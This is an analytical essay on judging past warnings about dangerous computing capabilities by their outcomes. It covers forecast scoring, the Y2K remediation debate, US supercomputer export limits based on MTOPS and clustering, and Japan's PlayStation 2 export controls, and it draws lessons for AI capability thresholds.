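# Past warnings about dangerous computing, what happened next, and what that means for AI thresholds

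## What a danger claim says and how it can be checked later

A danger claim is a public statement that a computing capability will enable serious harm. Governments, companies and researchers have repeatedly made such claims about capabilities such as fast processors, strong encryption, a program that writes text, and faked video, usually to justify a restriction. In April 2000, for example, Japan's Trade Ministry began requiring a special permit to export Sony's PlayStation2 game console, parts of which processed images about as quickly as a missile guidance system must, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, by the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017), describes a computer system in nine British hospitals that began getting pregnant women's dates of birth wrong in January 2000. More than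 150 women received false results from pathology tests, and the fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

AI developers and governments now write danger claims into their rules. Past danger claims are evidence about how such rules go wrong, but only if someone can check whether each one was right.

Most of these capabilities are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian uses and uses that can cause serious harm. A ban would sacrifice the civilian uses, so regulators tend to set a threshold, a stated level of speed, computing power or tested ability at which a restriction or safeguard begins to apply. That level has to be checkable against a specification sheet or test result. Danger can't be measured that way, so regulators use a proxy measure, something easy to measure that stands in for danger. The classic example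 is operations per second. A processor's speed is easy to establish and gives some indication of whether the machine could run a weapons simulation, but that link is an assumption, and it can weaken while the threshold stays the same.

### The parts of a claim

A danger claim, fully spelled out, has five parts.

1. The measure: the quantity or test result that supposedly marks the capability as dangerous.
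2. The harm: what the capability would let somebody do, or what it would cause by itself.
3. The actor: who would do it, and whether they lack other means.
4. The control: whether a restriction can actually keep the capability from that actor.
5. The date: by when the harm should appear if nobody intervenes.

In the warning about the console, the measure was image-processing speed and the harm was its use in missile guidance. The actor was apparently a hostile state with missiles but poor electronics, and the control was the permit. Press reports gave no date.

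The parts of a danger claim can fail separately. A forecaster may name the right harm but be ten years early, or be right about the harm and the date while the restriction does nothing because the capability is already on sale everywhere. A single verdict of "right" or "wrong" on the whole claim hides which part failed, and a regulator would need to know that to write a better rule.

### Four outcomes, and a score for probabilities

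A warning is correct if the harm follows. It is a false alarm if the harm does not come and restrictions do not explain its absence. A reassurance that no serious harm will come is correct if none does, and a miss if it proves wrong. Harm or a capability that arrives without warning, or is sooner or larger than anyone forecast, is also a miss.

Engineers who test safety software use the same four boxes. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), a study of software that tries to predict risky behaviour by AI agents, labels them true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. It cautions against judging the software only by how many of its answers are correct. Suppose that 5 of 100 new technologies turn out to be dangerous. An official who reassures the public every time is right in 95 cases but misses every danger. The paper also uses two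 measures that reveal this problem: precision, the share of warnings that were right, and recall, the share of real dangers that drew a warning. An official who warned about all 100 technologies would have perfect recall but a precision of 5%.

Public arguments about past scares are nearly always about precision, the share of feared harms that came true. Recall, the share of actual harms that someone warned about, is much harder to measure because it requires a list of the harms nobody warned about. Low precision doesn't prove bad judgement, since the right number of false alarms depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed harm. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith assume that calling out the village costs a tenth of the value of the sheep. The shepherd boy should then shout when there is a 10% chance of a wolf, even though he may be wrong nine times in ten.

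Treating a warning as a probability, as that example does, allows finer scoring. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about one in five of the events given a 20% chance should occur. Calibration alone is a weak test, because someone who knows that a tenth of all scares come true can say "10%" every time and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell one scare from another.

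The Brier score also rewards forecasters for giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, and lower is better. The example below compares two forecasters on the same three danger claims.

| Did the harm come? | Cautious forecaster | Squared error | Certain forecaster | Squared error |
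|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 |
| No | 60% | 0.36 | 100% | 1.00 |
| No | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.137 | | 0.333 |

If 50% or more counts as a "yes", both forecasters got two out of three right. Their Brier scores differ, and the certain forecaster's is worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would get by saying 50% each time. This is why *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) advises against ever using plain accuracy as the main measure on yes-or-no questions.

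Forecasters also can't expect to improve this score by overstating or understating the chance of an event. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p.

The Brier score gives little weight to errors about very rare events, which is a problem when judging forecasts of catastrophes. Saying 1% when the true probability is 0.1% adds 0.000081 to the expected penalty, while saying 60% when it is 40% adds 0.04, about five hundred times as much. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* makes the same criticism, that skill with very rare events cannot make up for errors in the middle of the range, and recommends also reporting the logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If a disaster occurs, a forecaster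 who said 0.1% gets a logarithmic penalty of 6.9 and one who said 1% gets 4.6, while their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.980.

Real danger claims seldom include the numbers needed to check them. A typical claim says that a capability "could" enable some harm but gives no probability or date, so its author can always answer that the harm has not happened yet. AI companies do not do much better. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the documents in which twelve of them set out which dangers they watch for and how they will respond. None of the twelve published probability or severity scores for its risk models, and only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. Even if claims came with probabilities, a few would not be enough to test calibration. Three forecasts can yield a Brier score, but checking whether events that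 someone gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time takes dozens of forecasts at about that level.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

When a warning leads to a restriction or a repair and the harm never comes, either the remedy worked or there was little to remedy. Without close examination, the two cases look the same. Writers on disaster planning use the term "preparedness paradox" for cases where good preparation makes the danger look smaller than it was.

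The Year 2000 bug, or Y2K, is the most prominent example in computing. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved scarce storage by writing years with two digits, so their software might read 2000 as 1900. During the 1990s the warnings spread from payroll and accounting programs to lifts, power stations and aircraft. The danger claim was unusually easy to check because it needed no hostile actor and everybody knew the date. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites an estimate that the United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K. Thomas gives $300 billion to $500 billion for the world but admits that the evidence for the figure is poor. On 1 January 2000 very little of consequence broke.

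The best evidence that Y2K repairs mattered comes from engineers who set clocks forward on unrepaired systems. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear operator set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and the reactor shut down. Chrysler tried the same at an assembly plant in 1997 and found that the security system let nobody in or out. Britain's Ministry of Defence discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. These examples come from Thomas, who had a stake in the answer after running Deloitte's international Y2K consulting business, but they are observed failures. They don't show how long the failures would have lasted. When the equipment that reports runway visibility at British airfields shut down because of the date on the morning of 1 January 2000, staff quickly fixed it.

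The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, made the case that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and confined itself to critical systems. Taskforce 2000, a British organisation, told travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Neither country suffered noticeably, and neither did the small businesses and schools that had done nothing. There had also been a rehearsal. Many organisations entered their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultancy Gartner expected 35% of all failures to fall in that year, which implies roughly twice as many in 2000. Since Quiggin knew of no failures of critical systems in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was zero, with or without further repairs. For most systems he would have waited and fixed whatever failed. (Thomas does record a fault in December 1999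 that made card terminals across Britain reject valid cards, and retailers put their losses at $5 million. Whether that counts as critical is a matter of taste.)

Much depends on whether Italy shows what happens without a remedy. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations with World Bank money, argued that it does not. Automated tools had cut the price of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few cents, so late starters could do the same work cheaply and quickly. The Senate committee added that multinational companies had fixed their foreign sites, and that many organisations abroad had set their clocks back. Quiggin replied that if the danger lay in vast numbers of devices that someone had to check one by one, nobody could have reused the Americans' results, and if reusing them did work, Australia should have done it too.

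According to figures Thomas reproduces, in 1999 the United States spent about $195 on Y2K per telephone line, a rough proxy for the number of computer systems, and Italy spent $97. Italy's uneventful new year is decent evidence that the English-speaking countries overspent. It is much weaker evidence that there was nothing to fix, because Italy still spent half as much per line as the United States did.

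Checking each part of the claim is more useful than arguing over the whole. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors built into machinery, would fail. According to the Senate committee, tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%. Repairs can hardly explain a gap that size because, as Quiggin observes, owners could not repair such chips without scrapping the equipment around them. That part of the warning was a false alarm. The fear that failures would cascade from one system to the next was probably a false alarm too. Thomas himself accepts that systems depended on one another less tightly than people had feared, and that suppliers, consultants and headline-seekers had exaggerated the threat. But the faults in business software were real, and programmers corrected thousands of them.

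It is still unclear how much damage those faults would have done. The Cooperation Center wrote that the full extent of the threat "will never be known". The Senate committee judged the spending justified, but largely because of what its members had reason to believe in 1998 and early 1999, rather than what would have happened. The failures that did occur are also hard to count. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them.

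Quiggin could find no serious evaluation of the Y2K programme afterwards in either Australia or the United States, and he thought incentives explained why. A manager who argued for waiting risked blame for any breakdown, while one who argued for fixing everything could credit the repairs if nothing happened. Once the date had passed, nobody who had backed the programme had much reason to evaluate it. Quiggin returned to the subject after twenty-five years in *Y2K* and found that both camps still held the same positions.

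### Why famous cases give no error rate

People still retell the story of the game console that needed a military export permit. They have no such story to tell about a safeguard that worked, and even less to tell about a reassurance that proved correct. Any list of well-known scares therefore overrepresents the embarrassing ones, and its share of false alarms is weak evidence of how often warnings in general are wrong.

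Research on health and environmental scares shows how much the share of warnings judged false can depend on which cases are counted. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had compiled. He found 18 valid warnings and 13 mistaken ones, or about 42% false, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources of his book of the same name. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, started from 88 cases that various writers had cited as false alarms leading to needless regulation. After checking them, they judged only four, or under 5%, to be false alarms.

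Definitions account for part of the difference. Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent. This excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, a clear false alarm in the ordinary sense, because no authority ever restricted the vaccine. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently. Their broader conclusion, that false alarms are rare compared with misses, is stronger than their evidence supports, because neither group of cases was drawn from all warnings. Their 88 cases came from writing that complained about over-regulation, and many of the misses came from an earlier volume made up entirely of ignored warnings.

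Their count shows that a reputation for being a false alarm is poor evidence that a warning was wrong. About a third of the 88 supposed false alarms turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, and the science was still unsettled for roughly another third. Mazur similarly found that warnings hyped by journalists or their sources were as likely to be valid as the rest. He deliberately chose cases a generation old because the verdicts on many of them had changed since the 1970s.

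Computing has had fewer such episodes, and most are more recent. The famous ones can show which part of a claim was wrong, and sometimes why. Calculating an error rate would also require counting the forgotten warnings and reassurances, and separately counting the cases that nobody can yet decide.

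## Measuring danger by computing speed: supercomputer export limits

For much of the Cold War, the United States and its allies required a government permit for nearly every computer bound for a communist country. Such rules, called export controls, require government permission to send goods, software or knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals. The computer controls were based on the claim that fast computers would help hostile states design nuclear weapons, break codes and track submarines. From 1991 to 2006, US officials used a single number for computing speed to measure that danger, much as governments now use numbers to measure the danger of AI chips and of the computing power used to train AI models.

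### From a list of machines to one number

The allies coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), founded in 1949, whose members could block one another's sales. Personal computers made a blanket policy impossible, because manufacturers worldwide were selling millions of them through more channels than any government could watch. In January 1985 the US Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of these machines, including the IBM PC-XT. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments, describes how officials then tried to separate supercomputers from everything else.

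The United States and Japan, the two main producers of supercomputers, at first controlled exports by model name. In 1984 they agreed to coordinate exports of the ten or so fastest models, and they also controlled new models that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) per second. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to feel that licensing decisions were arbitrary. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a public definition of a supercomputer. Its first figure, 160 million operations per second, was the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1, a supercomputer from the 1970s. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

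An exporter could work out a machine's MTOPS from its specification sheet. The formula took the highest rate R at which a processor could perform operations, in millions per second, and adjusted it for W, the length in bits of the numbers it worked on:

MTOPS = R × (1/3 + W/96)

A 64-bit processor got full credit and a 32-bit processor got two-thirds. For a machine with several processors, the exporter added their ratings, with a discount for those after the first. The exporter didn't have to run a program, so the rating was quick to calculate and hard to dispute. But it took little account of the time a processor spends waiting for data from memory, which often determines how fast real programs run.

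The limit was soon out of date. In early 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics challenged President Clinton to raise it because the company was building workstations that exceeded it. The limit rose to 1,500 MTOPS in February 1994. The US government had wanted 2,000, but Japan would not agree to a limit that high.

### Four groups of countries

In January 1996 the United States stopped applying one limit to most of the world and sorted countries into four tiers. The table is based on *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003), a report for Congress.

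| Tier | Examples | Rule in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No licence needed |
| 2 | South America, South Korea, Poland, South Africa | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | Licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons users, above 7,000 for everyone |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Practically no exports |

The tiers made the export limits depend on the buyer's country as well as the computer's speed. When assigning a country to a tier, officials considered, among other things, whether it had weapons programmes of concern, how well it controlled its own exports and how good its relations with the United States were. This account comes from *Export Controls* (1998), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

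In Tier 3 the exporter also had to judge whether the buyer was civilian or military. That was hard in China, where many state companies had close military ties and the US government sometimes held the only useful information. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department went from approving 395 export licences for fast computers in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. In late 1997 Congress returned some of this responsibility to the government by passing a law that made exporters report every sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country and gave the government ten days to object.

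### Where a speed limit can work

Goodman and colleagues argued that a limit on computing speed makes sense only if three premises hold:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need fast computers, and slower machines cannot solve them or solve them only badly.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to pursue those uses.
3. Fast computers have features that let governments control them.

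The first two premises are needed to justify a limit, and the third is needed to enforce it. The first also depends on a less obvious assumption, that speed matters most for these problems and that a single number can measure it.

According to the study, all three premises held during the Cold War. Supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars each and were made in small numbers, so sellers could keep track of them. Goodman and colleagues call CoCom's control of fast computers "effective beyond reasonable expectations", because they knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly acquired and used a Western one. McLoughlin and Fergusson point to the woeful state of Soviet technology, discovered after the Eastern bloc collapsed, as evidence of CoCom's effect.

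The scarcity of smuggled machines is better evidence of CoCom's effect than the Soviet lag in computing, because Soviet computing had other handicaps and Russia did not catch up after CoCom dissolved in 1994. A companion GAO report from September 1998, also titled *Export Controls*, cites an Energy Department official who said that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS, and it mentions economic problems and a lack of customers. CoCom probably did keep Western supercomputers out of Soviet hands, but nobody knows how much of the Soviet lag it caused.

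The premises also determine where a limit can go. Let U be the speed of the fastest computer that a country of concern can get whatever the rules say, by buying it or building it. Let m be the lowest speed that any important use still out of reach requires. A limit T then has to satisfy

U < T < m

An export threshold should fall between U, the highest speed of computers too widely available to control, and m, the lowest speed needed for a use officials want to deny. A lower threshold would restrict computers that officials can't control, while a higher one would allow exports that enable a use they could have prevented. U rises every year as ordinary computers improve, while the speed needed for a given task tends to fall as programmers find better methods. Once U exceeds the speed a task needs, export controls can no longer keep the necessary hardware from anyone. The policy therefore depends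 on new, more demanding uses continuing to appear.

The F-22 fighter is the standard example of a use that U overtook. Its designers used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and by 2001 most new desktop computers ran at 2,000 to 6,000. But as Goodman and colleagues observe, a country that lacks the technology to manufacture an advanced fighter gains little from being able to design one. For nuclear weapons, the Energy Department concluded in 1998 that a new nuclear state could probably produce only rudimentary designs, for which personal computers are adequate. The designers of the first atomic bombs had used slide rules.

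The study estimated that U was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. It found one cluster of important military uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000. That left a narrow range in which to set a limit, and the study projected that U would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. It recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year.

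Their estimate of U was the weakest part of the study, which they had about three months to complete. They argued that a computer becomes uncontrollable roughly two years after it goes on sale, when owners start replacing it and the manufacturer loses track of the old machines. GAO found no empirical evidence for this. For instance, the study's threshold for when machines become too numerous to track ranged from 200 units to several thousand.

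GAO found that American companies dominated foreign sales of fast computers, that Japan and Germany had similar controls, and that American exporters knew of no sales lost to foreign rivals in Tier 3 countries. This is good evidence that China could not simply buy the computers from another country. It is weaker evidence against the Stanford argument, which was about thousands of American machines passing from owner to owner. The Commerce Department similarly objected that GAO's test of foreign availability was a Cold War concept.

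The government only partly followed the study. In 1996 it set the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 at 7,000 MTOPS, the top of the workable range. It set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, less than half the speed the study had called uncontrollable. Officials could not explain to GAO how they chose that figure.

Goodman and Wolcott returned to the question in 1998 with Patrick Homer. Their second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker than before. There were many military uses for fast computers, but it was becoming difficult to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern was likely to pursue effectively, and that would be much easier with a computer whose export could be controlled.

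### How fast the limit moved

The limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries is the most useful one to follow, because it applied to China, Russia and India and officials revised it repeatedly. The dates are announcement dates.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 (in force) | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
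| January 2002 | 190,000 |

From August 2000 the same limit applied to military buyers.

Over these six years the limit rose 27-fold, doubling every 15 months or so on average (72 months × ln 2 / ln(190,000/7,000)). But it didn't change for the first three and a half years, then rose by three-quarters, and then rose more than 15-fold in the next two and a half years. If the Stanford forecast of U was about right, the limit was too low to enforce from roughly 1997 until early 2000. The annual reviews that the study had recommended would have produced smaller steps.

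Meanwhile, the calculation had stopped using the upper bound, m. McLoughlin and Fergusson reproduce a table, drawn from the two Stanford studies, of military uses and the speeds of the computers that supported them. Comparing some of its rows with the limit shows when a civilian buyer in China could first buy a computer of each speed without a licence.

| Military use | Computer speed (MTOPS) | Limit passed that speed |
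|---|---|---|
| Strike aircraft design | 4,000–6,000 | By January 1996 |
| Modelling the seabed in shallow water for submarine design | 8,000–9,000 | July 1999 |
| Modelling turbulence around aircraft in extreme conditions | 15,500–17,500 | February 2000 |
| Nuclear blast simulation | 10,457–21,125 | August 2000 |
| Three-dimensional modelling and shock physics for nuclear weapons | 46,000–76,000 | January 2001 |
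| Processing signals from several towed sonar arrays | Over 120,000 | January 2002 (bottom of range) |

These speeds are only a rough guide to what each task needs, because a slower machine than the one an American laboratory used might also have worked. Still, the pattern is clear, and Defense Department officials confirmed it. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), they said the market, and what the administration believed it could control, had determined the 190,000 limit. The report also cites department data showing that computers at or below that speed met 98% of the department's military computing needs.

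Giving up m was reasonable if U really had risen that far, because a limit below U protects nothing. Whether the decision was sound therefore depended on how much computing power a determined country could get for itself.

### Clusters

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers joined by a network, with software that divides a problem into parts for them to work on at the same time. Each machine can be far below the export limit. In May 1999 a committee advising the Commerce Department reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available components, when the civilian limit for Tier 3 was 7,000.

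GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system ineffective largely because computers could be linked into clusters. Linking them added only 10% to 30% to their cost, the software was widely available, and universities around the world taught the programming. One of the clusters pictured in the report stood in a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. Goodman and colleagues recognized the danger in 1995 but gave clusters only minimal weight in their estimate of U. Their forecast of something over 16,000 MTOPS by 2000 was a miss because it was far too low for clusters. It looks sound for single machines. The White House expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001.

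However, a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS is less useful than a single machine with that rating. Its computers lose time distributing work and exchanging intermediate results, so adding up their MTOPS overstates what they can do together. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reported that commercial clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers. Some problems can't be divided at all. Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a vendor's software people had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. Livermore's analysts thought this would trouble India and China less, since both had plenty of cheap skilled labour.

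MTOPS was a poor measure even for single machines. Experts who met in December 1997 found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. By 2000, officials and manufacturers had told GAO that the measure was no longer valid.

They could not agree on a replacement, and none of the proposals dealt with clusters. Counting processors would have been simpler, but engineers disagreed about what counted as one. A standard test program would have measured real performance, but scores changed with the operating system, and designers could have built machines to get around the test. Another proposal was to control any computer fast enough to rank among the world's 500 most powerful. That limit would have moved automatically with technology, but it was not based on what a weapons designer needs.

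### Too strict and too lax at once

GAO called the controls ineffective in 2000 but also criticised nearly every decision to relax them, so its reports don't fully support either side of the argument.

Since 1997 the law had required the President to justify each new limit to Congress by examining whether other countries could supply such computers, listing all the computers' potential military uses and assessing how those uses would affect US security. The August 2000 report, which justified raising the limit to 28,000 MTOPS, discussed 22 military uses. The second Stanford study had identified 172 that ran on computers up to that speed, including 47 between the old limit and the new one. The report also did not mention that clusters had already exceeded the new limit, which would have supported raising the limit but also shown that the controls did not work. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001)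 found similar gaps in the justification for the January 2001 increase to 85,000 MTOPS.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 is the clearest case of a bad forecast. Intel's new Itanium processor was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, and a server with 32 of them came close to 190,000. Industry representatives told officials that such servers would flood the market in early 2002, and that foreign competitors would take the Chinese market if the limit wasn't raised. The President's report named ten companies as producers, but GAO contacted them and found that only Unisys was making the server by May 2002. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make it, because there was no software or demand for such a powerful machine.

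The Commerce Department could have formally studied foreign supply, but its officials told GAO that they had not done so because industry had made its case informally. The companies that supplied the forecast stood to gain from it. The department's own licensing records might have given officials reason to question industry's case. In 2001 the department received just 16 applications to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and it approved 15.

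The error's effect is less clear. The State Department conceded that the justification had shortcomings but said that clusters had made fast computers impossible to control anyway. An internal Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster does not match a single supercomputer. GAO agreed with the Defense Department analysis and argued that the new limit would let countries of concern buy machines they had struggled to build.

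This seems to conflict with GAO's verdict of 2000, but both can be true, because a control that fails to prevent something may still make it slower, more expensive and less reliable. Goodman and colleagues made this point in 1995, counting added cost and delay for an adversary as a benefit. By that standard, the 2002 relaxation gave up a benefit, though perhaps one that would not have lasted long. When the United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS on its own, the limit was still 28,000 under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser, voluntary system of 33 countries that had replaced CoCom. Its members also adopted 190,000 in December 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) wrote that change into US rules a year later. The forecast was wrong mainly about the date and the size of the market.

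### The machines that got through

At least one weapons laboratory broke the law to get these computers, which it would not have done if the danger had been imaginary. The United States had already refused several times to license computers for Russian nuclear work when IBM machines turned up at Sarov, where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. GAO counts 17 machines, while McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid the maximum fine, $8.5 million. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the computers to a new commercial centre in the same town. In China, US officials reportedly found a Sun Microsystems computer at the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a military weapons research facility. A Hong Kong distributor had allegedly sold it without a licence in 1997, and it went back to the United States that November.

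These cases strongly support the second premise, that capable adversaries wanted the machines. They are ambiguous about the third. Because of the controls, the buyers resorted to evasion and later lost the computers, but investigators only caught up after delivery. The cases also do not show that any weapon improved. The Energy Department's 1998 study found that a nuclear programme benefits from fast computers mainly when it has good data from real tests to feed into them, and that China stood to gain most, especially under a ban on testing. Russia, which received the computers in the best-documented diversion, probably had less to gain because it had already tested so often.

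A House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox, whose main concern was China, published a declassified report in May 1999. It found that Chinese buyers had got around US export policy, that they were clustering slower machines, and that the blurred line between private and state companies had let computers reach military users. It also complained that China had blocked inspections. China agreed to some visits in 1998, but about 700 were still outstanding in January 2002, including some for computers that had become too slow to fall under export controls. A visit could establish only where a computer was. Inspectors would have needed specialists to examine its internal data to learn what it had been calculating.

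The committee recommended that US intelligence agencies assess the threat from these exports every year. GAO had already asked the Defense Department in 1998 to work out how countries of concern used fast computers and at what speeds. Four years later, after the export limits had been relaxed several times, the department had still not done it. So there is no good public basis for judging whether the warning about China was correct.

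### A different formula in 2006

By early 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had all recommended abandoning MTOPS. In his last month in office, President Clinton supported ending the controls on fast computers altogether. One obstacle was that Congress had written MTOPS into the 1997 law. The Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that only a change in the statute could remove it.

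The department finally replaced the measure in April 2006 with adjusted peak performance, or APP, expressed in weighted teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second). The formula adds up the processors in a machine:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here R is a processor's peak rate of 64-bit floating-point operations, in trillions per second. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other kind. The new limit was 0.75. At a combined peak of one trillion operations per second, a machine with non-vector processors scored 0.3, well below the limit, while a vector machine scored 0.9, above it.

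The new formula gave more weight to the machines that governments still had some hope of controlling. In 2000 a Defense Department official had told GAO that his main concern was traditional supercomputers with specialised processors, which could solve military problems that clusters could not. Industry experts estimated the market for them at about 300 a year, few enough to track. The formula still used theoretical peak speed, and exporters were not to add together processors joined only by a local network, so a buyer could still build a cluster out of computers that each fell below the limit.

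## Controlling a mass-market product: the PlayStation 2

Sony's PlayStation 2 ran into US export limits on computing speed almost nine months before it went on sale. In June 1999 the Commerce Department determined that exporters would have to notify Washington before shipping the console to China, and that a buyer with links to the Chinese military would face a lengthy review. Sanger (1999), in *Letting the Chips Fall Where They May*, pointed out that a Chinese officer could instead send his teenagers to buy one at any of the five Toys "R" Us shops in Hong Kong, which Washington still considered a safe destination for advanced technology. Japan's rule on the console is better remembered than the American one.

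### What Japan's trade ministry did

The console went on sale in Japan on 4 March 2000, and Sony shipped 1.4 million in the first month. The public learned of the export controls on 16 April from the newspapers Mainichi and Asahi. A ministry official then confirmed that the government had imposed them in March, according to the Reuters report *Sony* (Chang, 2000). Sony said it had known about them since the launch.

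One ground for requiring a permit was encryption. The console's memory card had a copy-protection system called MagicGate, which relied on strong encryption, according to the technology website Make Tech Easier. At the time, Japan waived the permit for mass-market encryption products only if their keys were 64 bits or shorter. It dropped that condition in December 2000, according to Hirai's *暗号規制の歴史* ("History of encryption controls"), which mentions the console episode but gives no key length. A key longer than 64 bits would have been enough to require a permit, regardless of the console's graphics performance.

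The other reported reason for the controls was potential use in weapons. Hong (2000), in *Loosened Controls*, describes a permit requirement in early March because of the encryption, and further controls in April because the ministry believed the components could be adapted to weapons. Chang mentions only the March controls. Possibly nothing changed in April except that reporters heard about the concern over weapons.

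The law required a permit for shipments worth more than 50,000 yen, about $475. A console cost 39,800 yen, so a traveller could take one out of Japan without a permit, but not two. The Los Angeles Times, citing Asahi, reported a maximum penalty of five years in prison or a fine of $18,900. The value limit spared people paperwork on small shipments, but it was unrelated to a console's computing power.

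Sony already had permission to export to the United States and Europe, and its officials said the controls were little more than extra paperwork. On 18 April, two days after the first newspaper reports, the Kyodo news agency quoted the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, as saying that the ministry had simplified the procedure. Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000) carries his remark that the console was "after all, a general-purpose product". Some limits apparently survived, as Make Tech Easier cites reports that in May Sony still faced restrictions on shipments to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea.

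### Who said it could guide a missile

Neither the ministry official nor the minister mentioned missiles in the remarks the press quoted. Sony's spokesman confirmed the controls but declined to discuss military uses. The references to missiles came from other people, and readers can distinguish them using Widescreen Review's *Japan Slaps Export Controls On PlayStation2* (2000) and the Los Angeles Times.

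| Statement | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The government imposed export controls in March | An unnamed ministry official |
| The console is a general-purpose product | The trade minister, quoted by Kyodo |
| It counts as a product "related to conventional weapons" because its parts could serve in missile guidance | Unnamed industry sources, quoted by Kyodo |
| Parts of it process images as quickly as a small supercomputer, like a missile guidance system | Asahi |
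| It is one of many civilian goods with military uses | Kensuke Ebata, a military commentator, quoted by Asahi |
| It is fast enough to use in a missile, as with the Tomahawk | Unnamed military analysts |

The phrase "related to conventional weapons" is weaker evidence than it looks. Japan's controls follow the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, including encryption. Officials could therefore have put the console in that category solely because of the encryption in its memory card, and journalists could have taken "weapons" literally.

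The ministry had reasons to worry about diversion. In December 1998 South Korea's military sank a North Korean submarine that contained Japanese civilian radar and communications equipment, and in January 2000 police arrested two Japanese men on suspicion of illegally shipping parts for anti-tank rocket launchers to Iran. But neither case involved a fast processor.

Press coverage soon dropped the qualifications. In July, the Independent's *Sony's Trojan Horse* (2000) presented the missile danger as the established reason for the controls and attributed the console's fast graphics to the memory card. By the end of the year, the legal news site Out-Law reported that Japan had classified the console as a military weapon.

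### What the processor could do

Sony rated the console's processor, the Emotion Engine, at 6.2 billion floating-point operations a second. Two of its units almost exclusively repeated the calculations that move and light objects in a three-dimensional scene. If Sony's figure is treated as 32-bit arithmetic, the US formula gives 6,200 × (1/3 + 32/96), or roughly 4,100 MTOPS. That is above the 2,000 MTOPS reporting limit for civilian sales to China but below the 7,000 MTOPS licensing limit, which is consistent with the decision Sanger described.

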